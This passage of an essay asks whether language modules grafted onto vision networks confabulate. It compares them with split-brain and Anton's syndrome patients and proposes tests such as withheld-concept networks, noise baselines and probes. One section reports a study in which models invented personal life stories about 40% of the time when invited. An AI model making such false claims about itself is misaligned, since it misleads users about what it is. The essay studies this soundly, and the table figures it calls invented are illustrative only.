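| No | Yes | The blind woman who "saw" objects she had heard or touched | LLaVA-1.5 telling left from right when CLIP's own matching can't |

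The title question is about the third row, but P.S. belongs in the second. The hippo graft is still a thought experiment, so the best machine example in the third row is the verbalizer that Li and colleagues attached to an ordinary Llama. Nobody can say whether the real BEIT graft belongs in the second row or the third without a probe for hippos.

Even in the first row, answers can be wrong. The blue banana's colour seems to reach the language model, which still outputs "yellow". Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this example to explain what they call a semantic illusion, an error about something a model gets right when the question is worded differently.

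LLaVA-1.5's place in the fourth row depends on what "having" a concept means. The positions of objects can be recovered from CLIP's activations, so if that were enough to count as having the concept, LLaVA-1.5 would move to the first row.

Doctors have to sort patients in a similar way, and what a patient says may not help. Geschwind, in *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man*, describes a man who misnamed objects in his left hand, calling a coin a cigarette lighter and a screwdriver a rubber band. He could then draw the object with that hand or pick it out from a group. A second patient, who was confused, also gave bizarre names for things he was holding, but he couldn't pick them out. Geschwind concluded that this man had really lost the sensation. It took a test without words to tell the two apart. The first patient belongs in the second row, and the confused patient belongs in the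 third.

### Does Anton's syndrome fit?

Anton's syndrome is closer to the title question, but people with it could once see. Ursula Mercz had decades of visual memories, whereas a network that never distinguished hippos from elephants has no earlier ability to draw on. The module's knowledge of hippos comes from people's writing, so its inventions should resemble what people typically write about or photograph. The invented medical findings fit this prediction, because they tended to be the dramatic diseases that get into image collections.

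The syndrome's place in the table is also uncertain. Abutalebi, Arcari and colleagues (2007), in *Anton's Syndrome following Callosal Disconnection*, describe a patient who developed it after a stroke that affected only the left visual area and the corpus callosum. If the right visual area still worked, this patient may have been more like P.S., with some sight that couldn't reach speech. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that disconnection is probably the more common cause. One unusual patient is weak evidence for that, but the name "Anton's syndrome" may well cover both kinds of failure. Only patients whose visual areas no longer work at all are a good match for the module.

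They also differ in how much is missing. Patients with Anton's syndrome have lost nearly all their sight, while the imaginary hippo network cannot make one distinction but otherwise works. People blind in half of their visual field may be a better comparison. Geschwind cites an experiment by Warrington in which such patients saw part of a circle in their good half. Those unaware of their blind half tended to report a whole circle, while those aware of it reported an incomplete one. But nine of the eleven patients who completed shapes had tumours or signs of mental deterioration, so general impairment might explain the result.

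### What the similarities predict

Confabulating patients answer fluently and show no doubt. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, P.S. began his explanation of the shovel with "Oh, that's simple". After the man holding the coin called it a cigarette lighter, the examiners asked whether it had corners, and he replied, "Oh, yes, there's one, there's another." *Visual integration across fixation* reports that another split-brain patient, DDC, was very poor at matching pictures on opposite sides of his vision but felt very confident about his performance.

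If modules resemble these patients, their wording won't reveal which claims are invented, and follow-up questions will produce more invented detail instead of a correction. The evidence for the first prediction is good. The confidence scores that activation oracles wrote didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and descriptions of missing images read like descriptions of real ones. There is much less evidence about follow-up questions, because most of the experiments asked one question at a time.

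However, a module can contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its words. The probabilities the oracles gave to the candidate words were a good guide to which answers were right. Kim, Gal and colleagues likewise found that internal signals were more useful than a model's output for detecting the errors they call confabulations.

Patients and modules also base what they invent on general expectations. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) asked people questions they couldn't answer and collected the answers they made up. One invented answer said that GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows, splits a query into parallel parts. This was wrong, but the answer had the same structure as a correct explanation. Similarly, some patients with damage to the right side of the brain read the right half of a word correctly and guess the left half, so they read "level"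 as "novel".

Geschwind predicted from his cases that wrong answers would be related to the right one if some information still reached the speech areas, and would become more random as the disconnection became more complete. The BEIT graft supports the first part of this prediction, because the animals it wrongly named shared many properties with the animals in the pictures. The verbalizer that replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium also seems to have received part of the information.

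The second half doesn't apply to grafts. A module that receives no useful information usually produces likely text, so its errors can be predictable even when they are unrelated to the picture. This makes related errors harder to interpret. If a graft outputs "elephant" for a hippo, the network may have conveyed "large and grey", or the module may have produced the name of a common animal.

Pressure to answer is another similarity. *Creative brains* describes Gazzaniga's interpreter as unable to tolerate uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation in people, because most people who go blind from brain damage admit that they can't see. A module is under pressure to answer because its training almost never rewards "I cannot tell", so rewarding refusals should reduce invention. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues it did, and one model almost stopped giving unsupported answers when shown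 black images.

Geschwind's idea was that surviving visual areas can signal darkness, while destroyed or disconnected ones can't. This suggests that refusal training will help much less when the network lacks a distinction than when it is given a black image. A black image resembles darkness because it produces activations that a module can learn to recognise, whereas a missing distinction produces no such activations. After the training by Ahmed and colleagues, unsupported answers remained most common for wrong images from the same field. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it directly, since those images differed from the right ones in many ways.

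### What the differences predict

Split-brain patients grew up with the connection they later lost, while a graft is connected only after both networks have done most of their training. BT showed no sign of disconnection with only a small remnant of the corpus callosum, probably in part because the two hemispheres had always worked together. The parts of a graft have no shared history, so translating between them should be a bigger problem than the size of the connection. The results with verbalizers support this, since a copy of Llama could name currencies from Llama's activations but Ministral couldn't. In vision, label training improved BEIT's captions without a larger connecting layer, although it may also have taught BEIT new distinctions.

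A module also learns from other people's descriptions. Children learn the word "red" from other people too, but usually while looking at something red. The contrast is weaker if we consider only the brain's language areas. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue that these areas contain information only about how people talk about things. The areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog. In their view, deeper understanding requires passing information to other parts of the brain, which build models of objects, places and other minds.

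This difference predicts that when the network and a human observer would disagree, the module's description will tend to match the human's judgment. Evidence from verbalizers mostly supports this. For the shuffled people, LatentQA nearly always gave the countries that the names suggested. Rewarding an NLA for accuracy about the text also made it less likely to mention concepts that were only in the activations. The prediction is nearly untested for vision. Testing it would require pictures that the network misclassifies in a known way, such as a muddy rhinoceros that it groups with hippos.

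People may also confabulate to protect or make sense of themselves. Pantsar and Fabry (*How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, 2024) describe an emerging consensus that confabulation helps people understand events that matter to them, and they find no evidence that chatbots do anything similar. If language modules have no such motive, their claims about themselves should change easily with the instructions and shouldn't consistently flatter them.

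*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) tests something close to this. When a user described a personal experience and asked a model to respond in kind, the model invented a life story of its own on about 40% of turns, for example by claiming to have volunteered on a youth crisis line. The rate was about zero in conversations that didn't invite such stories, and an instruction could remove the behaviour, whereas no instruction cures Anton's syndrome. The models' predictions about their own vision don't suggest a consistent motive either, since most of the open models overestimated their accuracy but some commercial ones underestimated theirs. A module can still imitate people defending themselves, because its training text contains many examples.

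The last difference helps researchers. They can give a module the same activations thousands of times, or change one part and keep the rest. Asadi and colleagues repeated their diagnosis questions and counted how often each invented disease came up. A frozen module learns nothing between trials, whereas P.S. would have remembered his previous answer, and patients can learn tricks such as cross-cueing over years of testing. Researchers should therefore be able to measure how often modules invent things, while the split-brain literature mostly offers examples. They have already done this for missing and black images, but not yet for concepts that a vision network lacks.

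### Is "confabulation" the right word?

Many people favour "confabulation" because they object to "hallucination". In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out that hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and they argue that language models don't perceive anything. They think "confabulation" better describes how models make things up without recognising the error. They also compare language models to a left hemisphere working without the right one to give it context. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word is more considerate towards people with mental illness, but concedes that both terms treat machines like people. The blog post *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) calls the behaviour of patients and models identical, which is too strong given the differences above.

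The argument about perception is also weaker for a graft, because a graft processes a photograph or a camera feed. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) prefer "confabulation" for text-only models. But they find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition systems such as Whisper, which sometimes insert words that nobody spoke, especially when the sound is faint or unclear. An image captioner is more like Whisper than like a text-only chatbot. De Boer and colleagues stress that the resemblance to patients is in behaviour, not mechanism.

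Pantsar and Fabry reject both "confabulation" and "bullshit" as words for chatbot errors. On one definition they discuss, people who confabulate believe their stories, and researchers disagree about what else the term requires. Limiting it to false memories wouldn't help, they argue, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* defends "bullshit" on the grounds that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world. That description fits a graft badly, since its training ties words to pictures.

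Pantsar and Fabry prefer plain terms such as "inaccurate" or "wrong". These terms fit false statements, but not a module that guesses "hippopotamus" and happens to be right.

Asadi and colleagues propose "mirage" as a separate category from "hallucination", which they use for unsupported details within a real situation, such as an extra object in a photograph. In a mirage, the situation itself is false, because the model describes an image that nobody provided. A mirage can be correct in every detail, so the term covers lucky guesses. It doesn't cover the hippo graft, because the graft receives a real photograph that its network has processed.

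Even researchers who use "confabulation" disagree about what it means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between runs. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues use the word only for errors that persist however the question is phrased. They would call a wrong answer about sotorasib a semantic illusion, because the model can also give the right one.

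The test used by Kim, Gal and colleagues, which rewords each question about ten times, can't distinguish the second row of the table from the third. Rewording the question probably wouldn't have made P.S. say "snow", and it wouldn't have enabled Ursula Mercz to see. The researchers accept this limitation, and their definition covers both absent and inaccessible knowledge. A definition based on where the content comes from still suits language modules best, although nobody can apply it just by reading the module's output.

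### Letting the silent system answer

Split-brain researchers solved a similar problem by letting the right hemisphere answer without words, usually by pointing. De Haan and colleagues describe a more elaborate version with a patient called Joe. The experimenters flashed a digit to the left side of his vision, and he guessed aloud what it was. His left hand then pointed up or down to show whether the digit was higher or lower, until he named the right one. De Haan and colleagues caution that Joe may have known the digit all along and only had trouble saying it.

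Answering by hand isn't enough if the task itself involves words. In another experiment, patients saw faces made from two different halves. When they named the face, they mostly went by the half on the right, but when they picked a matching face, they mostly went by the half on the left, whichever hand they used.

The man who misnamed colours shows how words can spoil a sorting task. Geschwind's team showed him a red chip, told him it was red and asked him to pick up all the red chips. He worked slowly and included the chips of one shade of green, which he called "a different shade of red". He could then separate the red and green chips into piles. Geschwind thought the man had named each chip as he went and sorted by the wrong names. He might have avoided the mistake if the team had asked him to pick up all the chips like the first one, without naming the colour.

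For a perception network, the equivalent of pointing is a test of its activations that bypasses the language module. A probe is one such test, but it is trained on pictures that people have labeled, so it may assemble a category that the network never formed, as with the zebra. Matching is closer to what the patients did. Researchers could take the activations for one photograph of a hippo and check whether the most similar activations come from photographs of other hippos or of elephants. They would need labels only to score the result. If the hippos group together across different poses and backgrounds, the network separates the two animals, whatever the module outputs. If hippos and elephants are thoroughly mixed but the module still names them correctly, it is probably either combining information scattered across the activations or getting the answer from somewhere else.

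## Which experiments would show that a module is confabulating?

Researchers can show that a module is confabulating a concept only if they know that the network lacks it. This is hard to establish for a network that has already been trained, so it would be easier to leave the concept out of training deliberately. Researchers could train two networks, one with the concept and one without, attach the same kind of module to both and compare the descriptions. Zebras are a convenient choice because horses are a natural comparison and the closest published experiments also used zebras.

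### Two networks that differ in one concept

1. Train two perception networks with the same design, the same starting weights and the same number of photographs. One network's photographs include zebras. The other network gets pictures of other things instead.
2. Check the gap without using words. In the first network, activations for zebras should resemble those for other zebras more than those for horses, and a probe should separate the two animals. In the second network, neither should happen.
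3. Freeze both networks. Attach a copy of the same language model to each, with the same captions and the same kind of connecting layer.
4. Show both systems new photographs of zebras and horses and ask, "Is this a zebra or a horse?" Reverse the order of the names half the time, in case the module favours whichever comes first.
5. Count how often each module answers "zebra" for the zebras and for the horses.

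The second step is probably the hardest, because a network trained without photographs of zebras can still learn stripes and horse shapes separately, and a linear probe may be able to detect zebras from those features. To prevent this, the researchers could edit stripes onto pictures of horses and train the second network to produce the same activations for the plain and striped versions. If a probe still detects zebras after that, they should pick another concept.

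Researchers should also repeat the experiment with several pairs of networks, because any two networks differ somewhat by chance. It also helps to test the modules on a comparison that both networks have learned, such as giraffes and camels. If the second module also does worse on that comparison, its network may just be worse in general.

### How captions can reteach the concept

The connecting layer can learn from captions even when the network is frozen. Suppose the second network never grouped zebras together, but its activations still contain traces of stripes. If the graft's training data include captioned zebras, training will push the connecting layer to turn those traces into the word "zebra". The module would then name zebras by extraction, so the experiment would no longer test what the module makes up.

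The researchers therefore have to remove zebras from the graft's training data as well. They need to filter the pictures as well as the captions, because a photograph of zebras may have the caption "animals at a waterhole". They can then compare the activations before and after the connecting layer. If the activations for zebra pictures group together more clearly after the layer, the layer has learned something about zebras. The researchers should also ask the language model about zebras in plain text, to make sure it can still produce the word.

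This filtering can also spoil the comparison. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, removed zebras and other concepts from the paired pictures and captions used to join a vision model to a language model. The combined model then failed to recognise the missing concept, although both halves had learned it separately. In the zebra experiment, the first network's module might fail in the same way, and the comparison shows nothing if both modules fail.

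Their theory explains when a linear connecting layer T can translate a concept without examples. Let v stand for the vision model's representation of a concept and w for the language model's, and suppose that v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes). A linear layer preserves sums, so if it has learned to translate horses and stripes,

T(v(zebra)) = T(v(horse)) + T(v(stripes)) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

The result is the right word only if the language model also represents "zebra" as the sum of "horse" and "stripes". Gideoni and colleagues tested whether text and vision models share such relations, using 15,455 analogies like "king is to queen as man is to woman" and pictures of the 746 concepts involved. Text models ranked the right answer among the top ten for over 75% of the analogies, but vision models did so for under 45%. Some concepts, such as countries, are hard to photograph, so the gap may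 be smaller for animals.

Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) had more success with brain scans. In *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, they attached Llama 3.1 to scans of people looking at photographs. A version trained without any zebra trials described zebras as horses or giraffes. But when asked whether the person had seen a zebra, a surfer or an airplane, it correctly chose the zebra every time it gave a usable answer. A version trained without surfers was also right every time, and one trained without airplanes was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

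A module could succeed at this by picking whichever name was missing from its training, so Bosch and colleagues trained another version without any of the three names. It also did well. However, only one of the three options is an animal, so the module could choose correctly by knowing little more than that the answer was an animal. Choosing between a zebra and a horse would be much harder.

In both studies, the examples were missing only from the module's training. The vision model had learned about zebras, and the people in the scanner presumably knew what a zebra was. The full experiment should therefore be run once without zebras in the module's training captions, to test what the module fills in, and once with them, to test how much it can extract. In each run, the module on the first network shows whether the method can work at all.

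### Hits and false alarms

The numbers in this table are invented. The hit rate is the share of zebras for which the module answers "zebra", and the false-alarm rate is the share of horses for which it gives the same answer.

| Network | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras learned | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| Zebras withheld | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Untrained, with zebras in the graft's captions | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

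Suppose also that the module on the withheld network answers "zebra" for 39% of blank inputs. Its answers are then nearly the same for zebras, horses and blanks, so the module is filling in, and its choice between the two names comes from the language model's prior. A researcher who tested only zebras would miss this and report that the network recognises two zebras in five.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate prevents this mistake. A module that always answers "zebra" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the difference is zero. The difference is zero whenever the answer doesn't depend on which animal is in the picture, however common the word is.

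A difference of 2 points can easily arise by chance. With 500 photographs of each animal, its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 8. Narrowing that to 2 points either way would take roughly 4,600 photographs of each animal. The photographs also need similar backgrounds. If most of the zebras stand on dry grassland and most of the horses stand in green fields, a module can get a large difference from the grass.

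The third row points to extraction. The untrained network has learned nothing, so it can't have formed a concept of zebras. But random weights still preserve much of the information in a picture, and the module can learn to find the stripes by training on captions that mention zebras. A difference as large as 50 points would probably require a more powerful connecting layer than the linear one that Merullo and colleagues used, because GPT-J almost never named the right animal when connected to their untrained network.

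### Noise instead of brain signals

The blank inputs in this example are a blind baseline. If a module answers just as well without the network's activations, the quality of its answers doesn't depend on them. But a module may recognise a blank input as unusual, as some models do with black pictures.

Activations from a different photograph, picked at random, make a better baseline because they resemble the module's usual input. Bosch and colleagues did something similar by training a version of their system on scans shuffled so that they no longer matched their captions. This version tended to produce the same sentence every time. For one participant, its captions typically scored 0.46 for how well they matched the photographs, compared with 0.81 for the real system and 0.87 for captions written by people.

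Research on turning EEG, electrical activity recorded from the scalp, into text shows what can happen without such a baseline. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a design that several earlier studies had built on. An encoder processes the EEG of a person reading a sentence, and a pretrained language model tries to produce that sentence. They trained each system on either EEG or random numbers, then tested it on one or the other. The table gives the results for two language models, BART and T5, as BLEU-1 scores, which measure how many of the output's words appear in the sentence the person read.

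| Trained on | Tested on | BART | T5 | BART, given the correct earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 16.6 | 39.3 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 15.4 | 39.3 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 16.0 | 39.7 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 15.5 | 39.7 |

The EEG made almost no difference. When someone read a sentence from a film review, the BART system trained on EEG wrote, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The last column shows why earlier results looked much better. Those tests used teacher forcing, which means that the language model received the correct words so far at each step and had to predict only the next one.

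Training on noise makes this a stronger test, since a system trained only on EEG might do badly on noise just because noise is unfamiliar. When a system has been trained on noise, its score shows how well it can do using only what it learned from the training sentences. The test shows that these systems weren't using information about language in the EEG, not that the EEG contains none.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, got the same result with eight models on the same collections of recordings. They blamed the recordings, because a person's EEG for the same sentence changes from day to day. In their new collection, participants silently recalled each sentence 4 or 16 times over several days. The researchers also trained models to match a numerical summary of the sentence, rather than scoring generated text. The correlation with the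 right summary was 9% to 17% for EEG and 1% to 7% for noise.

This is better evidence that the signal contributes something, but that contribution is far less than producing a sentence. The same sentences were apparently in the models' training data. The noise figures are also identical to those for the older recordings, so the researchers may not have run a separate noise test on the new ones.

Other researchers tried to build systems that can't ignore the signal. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older system recovered 2.04% of a sentence's content words from EEG and exactly the same share from noise. The paper's own system, SemKey, recovered 2.71% from EEG and 0.04% from noise, where it produced gibberish. This drop shows that SemKey's output depends on its input, but SemKey may only need an input that looks like EEG. A more informative result is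 that SemKey's text was closer to the right sentence than to 23 others 16.2% of the time, about four times the chance rate. But SemKey still misses more than 97% of the content words, so most of the details in its sentences are probably invented.

A simple control is to run the language model alone. *EEGHyena2* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-2 received the same opening words as the EEG systems but no EEG. After those opening words, every method recovered less than 3% of the content words, and Llama-2 recovered slightly more than the paper's own system.

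*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes a system that decodes a short intermediate description, called "anchors", from the EEG, which a language model then expands into a sentence. Its control replaces the decoded anchors with random ones, but a decoder that had only learned which anchors are common might also beat random ones. Anchors decoded from the EEG for a different sentence would be a stricter comparison.

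### Untrained networks with explainable features

An untrained network allows the opposite control, because the module still receives information about the input but the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on a popular method for explaining language models. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model is given the passages that activate a feature most and writes an explanation of the feature. The explanation scores well if a language model can use it to predict which words activate the feature.

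Heap and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. Explanations for the random copies often scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. In another control, they replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

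The high-scoring explanations of random networks were true. A word usually enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random weights preserve enough of that pattern for some features to respond to one particular word. An explanation such as "active on the word 'river'" can therefore be accurate without describing anything the network has learned. In trained models, the features in later layers were less tied to single words, while in random copies they stayed simple in every layer, a difference the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues stress that trained models may well have meaningful features, but a high average score can't establish that they do.

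Sparse autoencoders can also score well without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model's trained weights but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Explanations still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The team also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data.

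If a grafted module succeeds on an untrained network, the module and its captions can supply the concept by themselves. This doesn't prove that they do so when the module is attached to a trained network. Training often removes detail, so a trained network may have discarded the stripes that a random one passes on. A poor result on the untrained network is also ambiguous, because random activations may be in a format that the connecting layer can't use.

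### Probes that learn the answer

The second step of the zebra experiment relies on probes, and a probe can find a distinction by learning it itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) suggested measuring this with a task that has no real pattern. They were testing whether the activations of the language model ELMo indicate each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them.

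Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The complex probe can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about which layer represents something better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

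In the zebra experiment, researchers could give each animal a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same animals. If the probe learns these labels nearly as well as "zebra" and "horse", its success with the real names is weak evidence of what the network itself can do.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks. Its own method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the paper showed the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels exclude any contribution from the network. A network that recognises individual horses by their markings would make random labels for those horses easy to learn. High selectivity also has limits, because a selective probe can still combine stripes and horse shape to identify a zebra.

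Probes are most useful when the network has never been trained on words. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 Go games with human comments. Linear probes on the activations of two Go-playing networks could predict whether a comment mentioned terms such as "ko" or "atari", and they predicted best from the later layers. If a module attached to one of these networks described a ko, a matching prediction from such a probe would be independent evidence that the activations contained that information. It wouldn't show that the network used the information to choose its moves.

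### Facts that only the module has learned

Researchers can also change the module and leave the network as it is. When Li and colleagues taught a verbalizer facts about invented people, it attributed those facts to a target model that had never learned them. In a similar test for vision, researchers could train the module on text about an invented breed of horse, the Tellan, which has a white ring around its left ear. They would then show the graft photographs of ordinary horses, tell it that the horses are Tellans and ask it to describe them. Any mention of the ring would have to come from the text, because the ring appears in neither the network's training data nor the photographs.

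This test shows how readily knowledge from text ends up in a visual description, but probably not how often this happens in normal use, since recent training makes the new words unusually likely. A second module, trained on text about a breed with no ring, would show how often a module mentions rings without having read that the breed has one.

An experiment should also check whether the facts can be read from the network's activations. In the test where the target had learned about the invented people, Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the target's activations. It was right for 18% to 38% of the people, depending on the attribute, which is no better overall than the verbalizers. The facts may have been hard to read from those activations, in which case even a faithful verbalizer would have scored badly. For future tests, Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the two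 models answer differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, that would suggest it is reading them.

### Adding and removing a concept

Another approach is to edit the activations before they reach the module. Suppose researchers find the direction in the first network's activations that separates zebras from horses, and remove it. If the module's hit rate falls from 90% to about 40%, its answers depended on that direction. If the hit rate stays the same, the module may be confabulating, or the activations may contain the same information in another form that the edit missed.

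Bosch and colleagues did a version of this with their brain scans. They selected the 1% of locations that respond most strongly to faces and raised or lowered the recorded activity there. Raising it made the captions more likely to mention people in scenes without any, and lowering it removed people from captions of scenes that contained them. Both effects grew with the size of the change. The words about people therefore depended on the scan. However, very large changes may produce activity that no brain would show.

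Adding a concept to a network's activations while it processes a blank picture tests whether the module can read the concept without help from the scene. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) showed a white picture to the vision encoder of Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and added one feature from a sparse autoencoder to the encoder's activations. They asked the model what it saw, then generated pictures from its answer. These pictures activated the feature more than random photographs did 67.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Randomly chosen features and random directions of the same length scored much lower.

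A more common method explains a feature from the photographs that activate it most. It scored higher, at 72% to 79%, but it sometimes described backgrounds as animals. Ferrando and colleagues looked at 300 features for which the two methods gave very different results. With InternVL3, another vision-language model, the common method made this mistake on up to 125 features, while the method that used a white picture never did. For instance, the common method described a feature for tangled branches as a bird on a branch, because the photographs often contained birds.

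Larger language models gave better explanations, which could mean that they read the activations better or guess better from partial information. Adding a feature to the activations also can't show that the network learned a concept. Researchers could add a zebra direction to the second network's activations and get the answer "zebra" even if no photograph would produce that direction.

### Behaviour without words

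Researchers can check the module's claims by testing the network's behaviour without the module. They can test a vision network on matching or on the task it was trained on. For a network that plays Go, they can set up positions in which only a player who takes account of ko would choose the best move. If the network keeps choosing a bad move, the module's explanation about ko is suspect, however fluent it is.

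Good behaviour is weaker evidence for the module's description than it seems, because the network may reach the right move in a way the module doesn't describe. Failure doesn't prove the description false, because a network may represent a distinction that its task never requires.

Experimenters could also use the network's behaviour to check a module's words directly, if changing the words changed what the network does. This test is impossible in an ordinary graft, because the module's output never returns to the network.

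Roy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Words are correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour fits them, and causally faithful if changing them changes the behaviour to match. The researchers tried to achieve causal faithfulness by feeding the decoder's words back into the agent as an extra input. This made little difference because the agent's memory already contained the same information.

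Their solution, Causal Self-Talk, makes the words necessary. During training, they sometimes replace the agent's memory with its memory from the start of the episode, while leaving its latest message in place. The message is then the agent's only record of what it has found out since. They tried three training goals:

- The agent should earn as much reward as possible after the reset.
- The agent should rebuild the memory it would otherwise have had.
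- The agent should act as it would have acted without the reset.

The method was tested in a virtual building with five rooms. Four identical ducks stand in the outer rooms, each with a tag such as "dax" or "plork" that the agent can read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent gets an instruction such as "Collect a dax" and a reward for reaching the right duck. It then returns to the middle room for another instruction. The tags usually stay where they are but have a 10% chance of being shuffled, so the agent has to remember their locations and notice when they change. The agent's messages state which tag is in which room.

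To test causal faithfulness, the researchers reset the agent's memory, inserted a message that placed the requested duck in a random room and recorded where the agent went next. When messages covered all four tags in a fixed format, agents trained in any of the three ways followed the inserted message far more often than agents with ordinary decoders. The effect was weaker with sentences about one tag, where training for reward worked best and training to rebuild the memory didn't work. When no message was inserted, the ordinary decoders' messages matched the agent's behaviour about as well as the new agents' messages did, so observation alone wouldn't have revealed the difference.

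Causal Self-Talk can't check a module on a network that must stay frozen, because it trains the agent to use the module's words. This training might also create the ability the words describe. Suppose a robot can't tell zebras from horses, and engineers train it to act differently when its module outputs "zebra". The training may then teach its vision system to tell them apart. Researchers would have to test the robot for this ability, without words, before and after the training.

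An agent that follows inserted messages may also still get its own messages wrong. Roy and colleagues trained the messages on the true locations of the ducks, not on the agent's beliefs about them, so a message might name the right room when the agent was about to go to the wrong one. A module therefore has to pass both tests of faithfulness.

### Asking a module what its network can tell apart

None of these experiments directly tests a capability claim such as "I can tell zebras from horses". To test such claims, researchers could list 100 pairs of similar animals, measure which pairs the frozen network distinguishes, and then ask the module about every pair.

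Suppose the network separates 80 of the 100 pairs. A module that always claims to distinguish them is right 80% of the time, but its answers don't show which pairs the network separates. To test for this, we can subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. The hit rate is now the share of separable pairs that the module claims to distinguish, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other pairs that it claims to distinguish. Always answering "yes" gives 100% for both, so the difference is zero. A module that claims to distinguish 76 of the 80 separable pairs and 5 of the other 20 has rates of 95% and 25%, a difference of 70 points.

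Even 70 points might come from general knowledge of which animals are easy to confuse. To test for that, researchers could ask the modules on the two matched networks about zebras and horses many times, in different words. If the module on the first network answers "yes" 90% of the time and the module on the second 88% of the time, the claim hardly depends on the network it is supposed to describe. A better test would use ten or more networks, each with a different concept withheld, and check whether each module claims an ability less often for the concept withheld from its own network.

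A single photograph is weak evidence about an ability, so the researchers should give the module the network's activations for a mixture of unlabelled photographs of zebras and horses. A module that compares these activations and finds two groups would be basing its answer on the network. The researchers should accept "I don't know" as an answer and record the probability of "yes" as well as the word the module outputs, because in earlier experiments the probabilities were often more informative than the statements.

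Researchers may be able to train modules to do this on networks whose abilities have been measured, and then test them on new networks. The scoring would have to reward knowledge of the particular network, because the models that Kim and Moon trained learned little more than their average accuracy. A module could likewise learn that most vision networks separate about 80 of the 100 pairs, and still report that its own network can distinguish zebras from horses when it can't.
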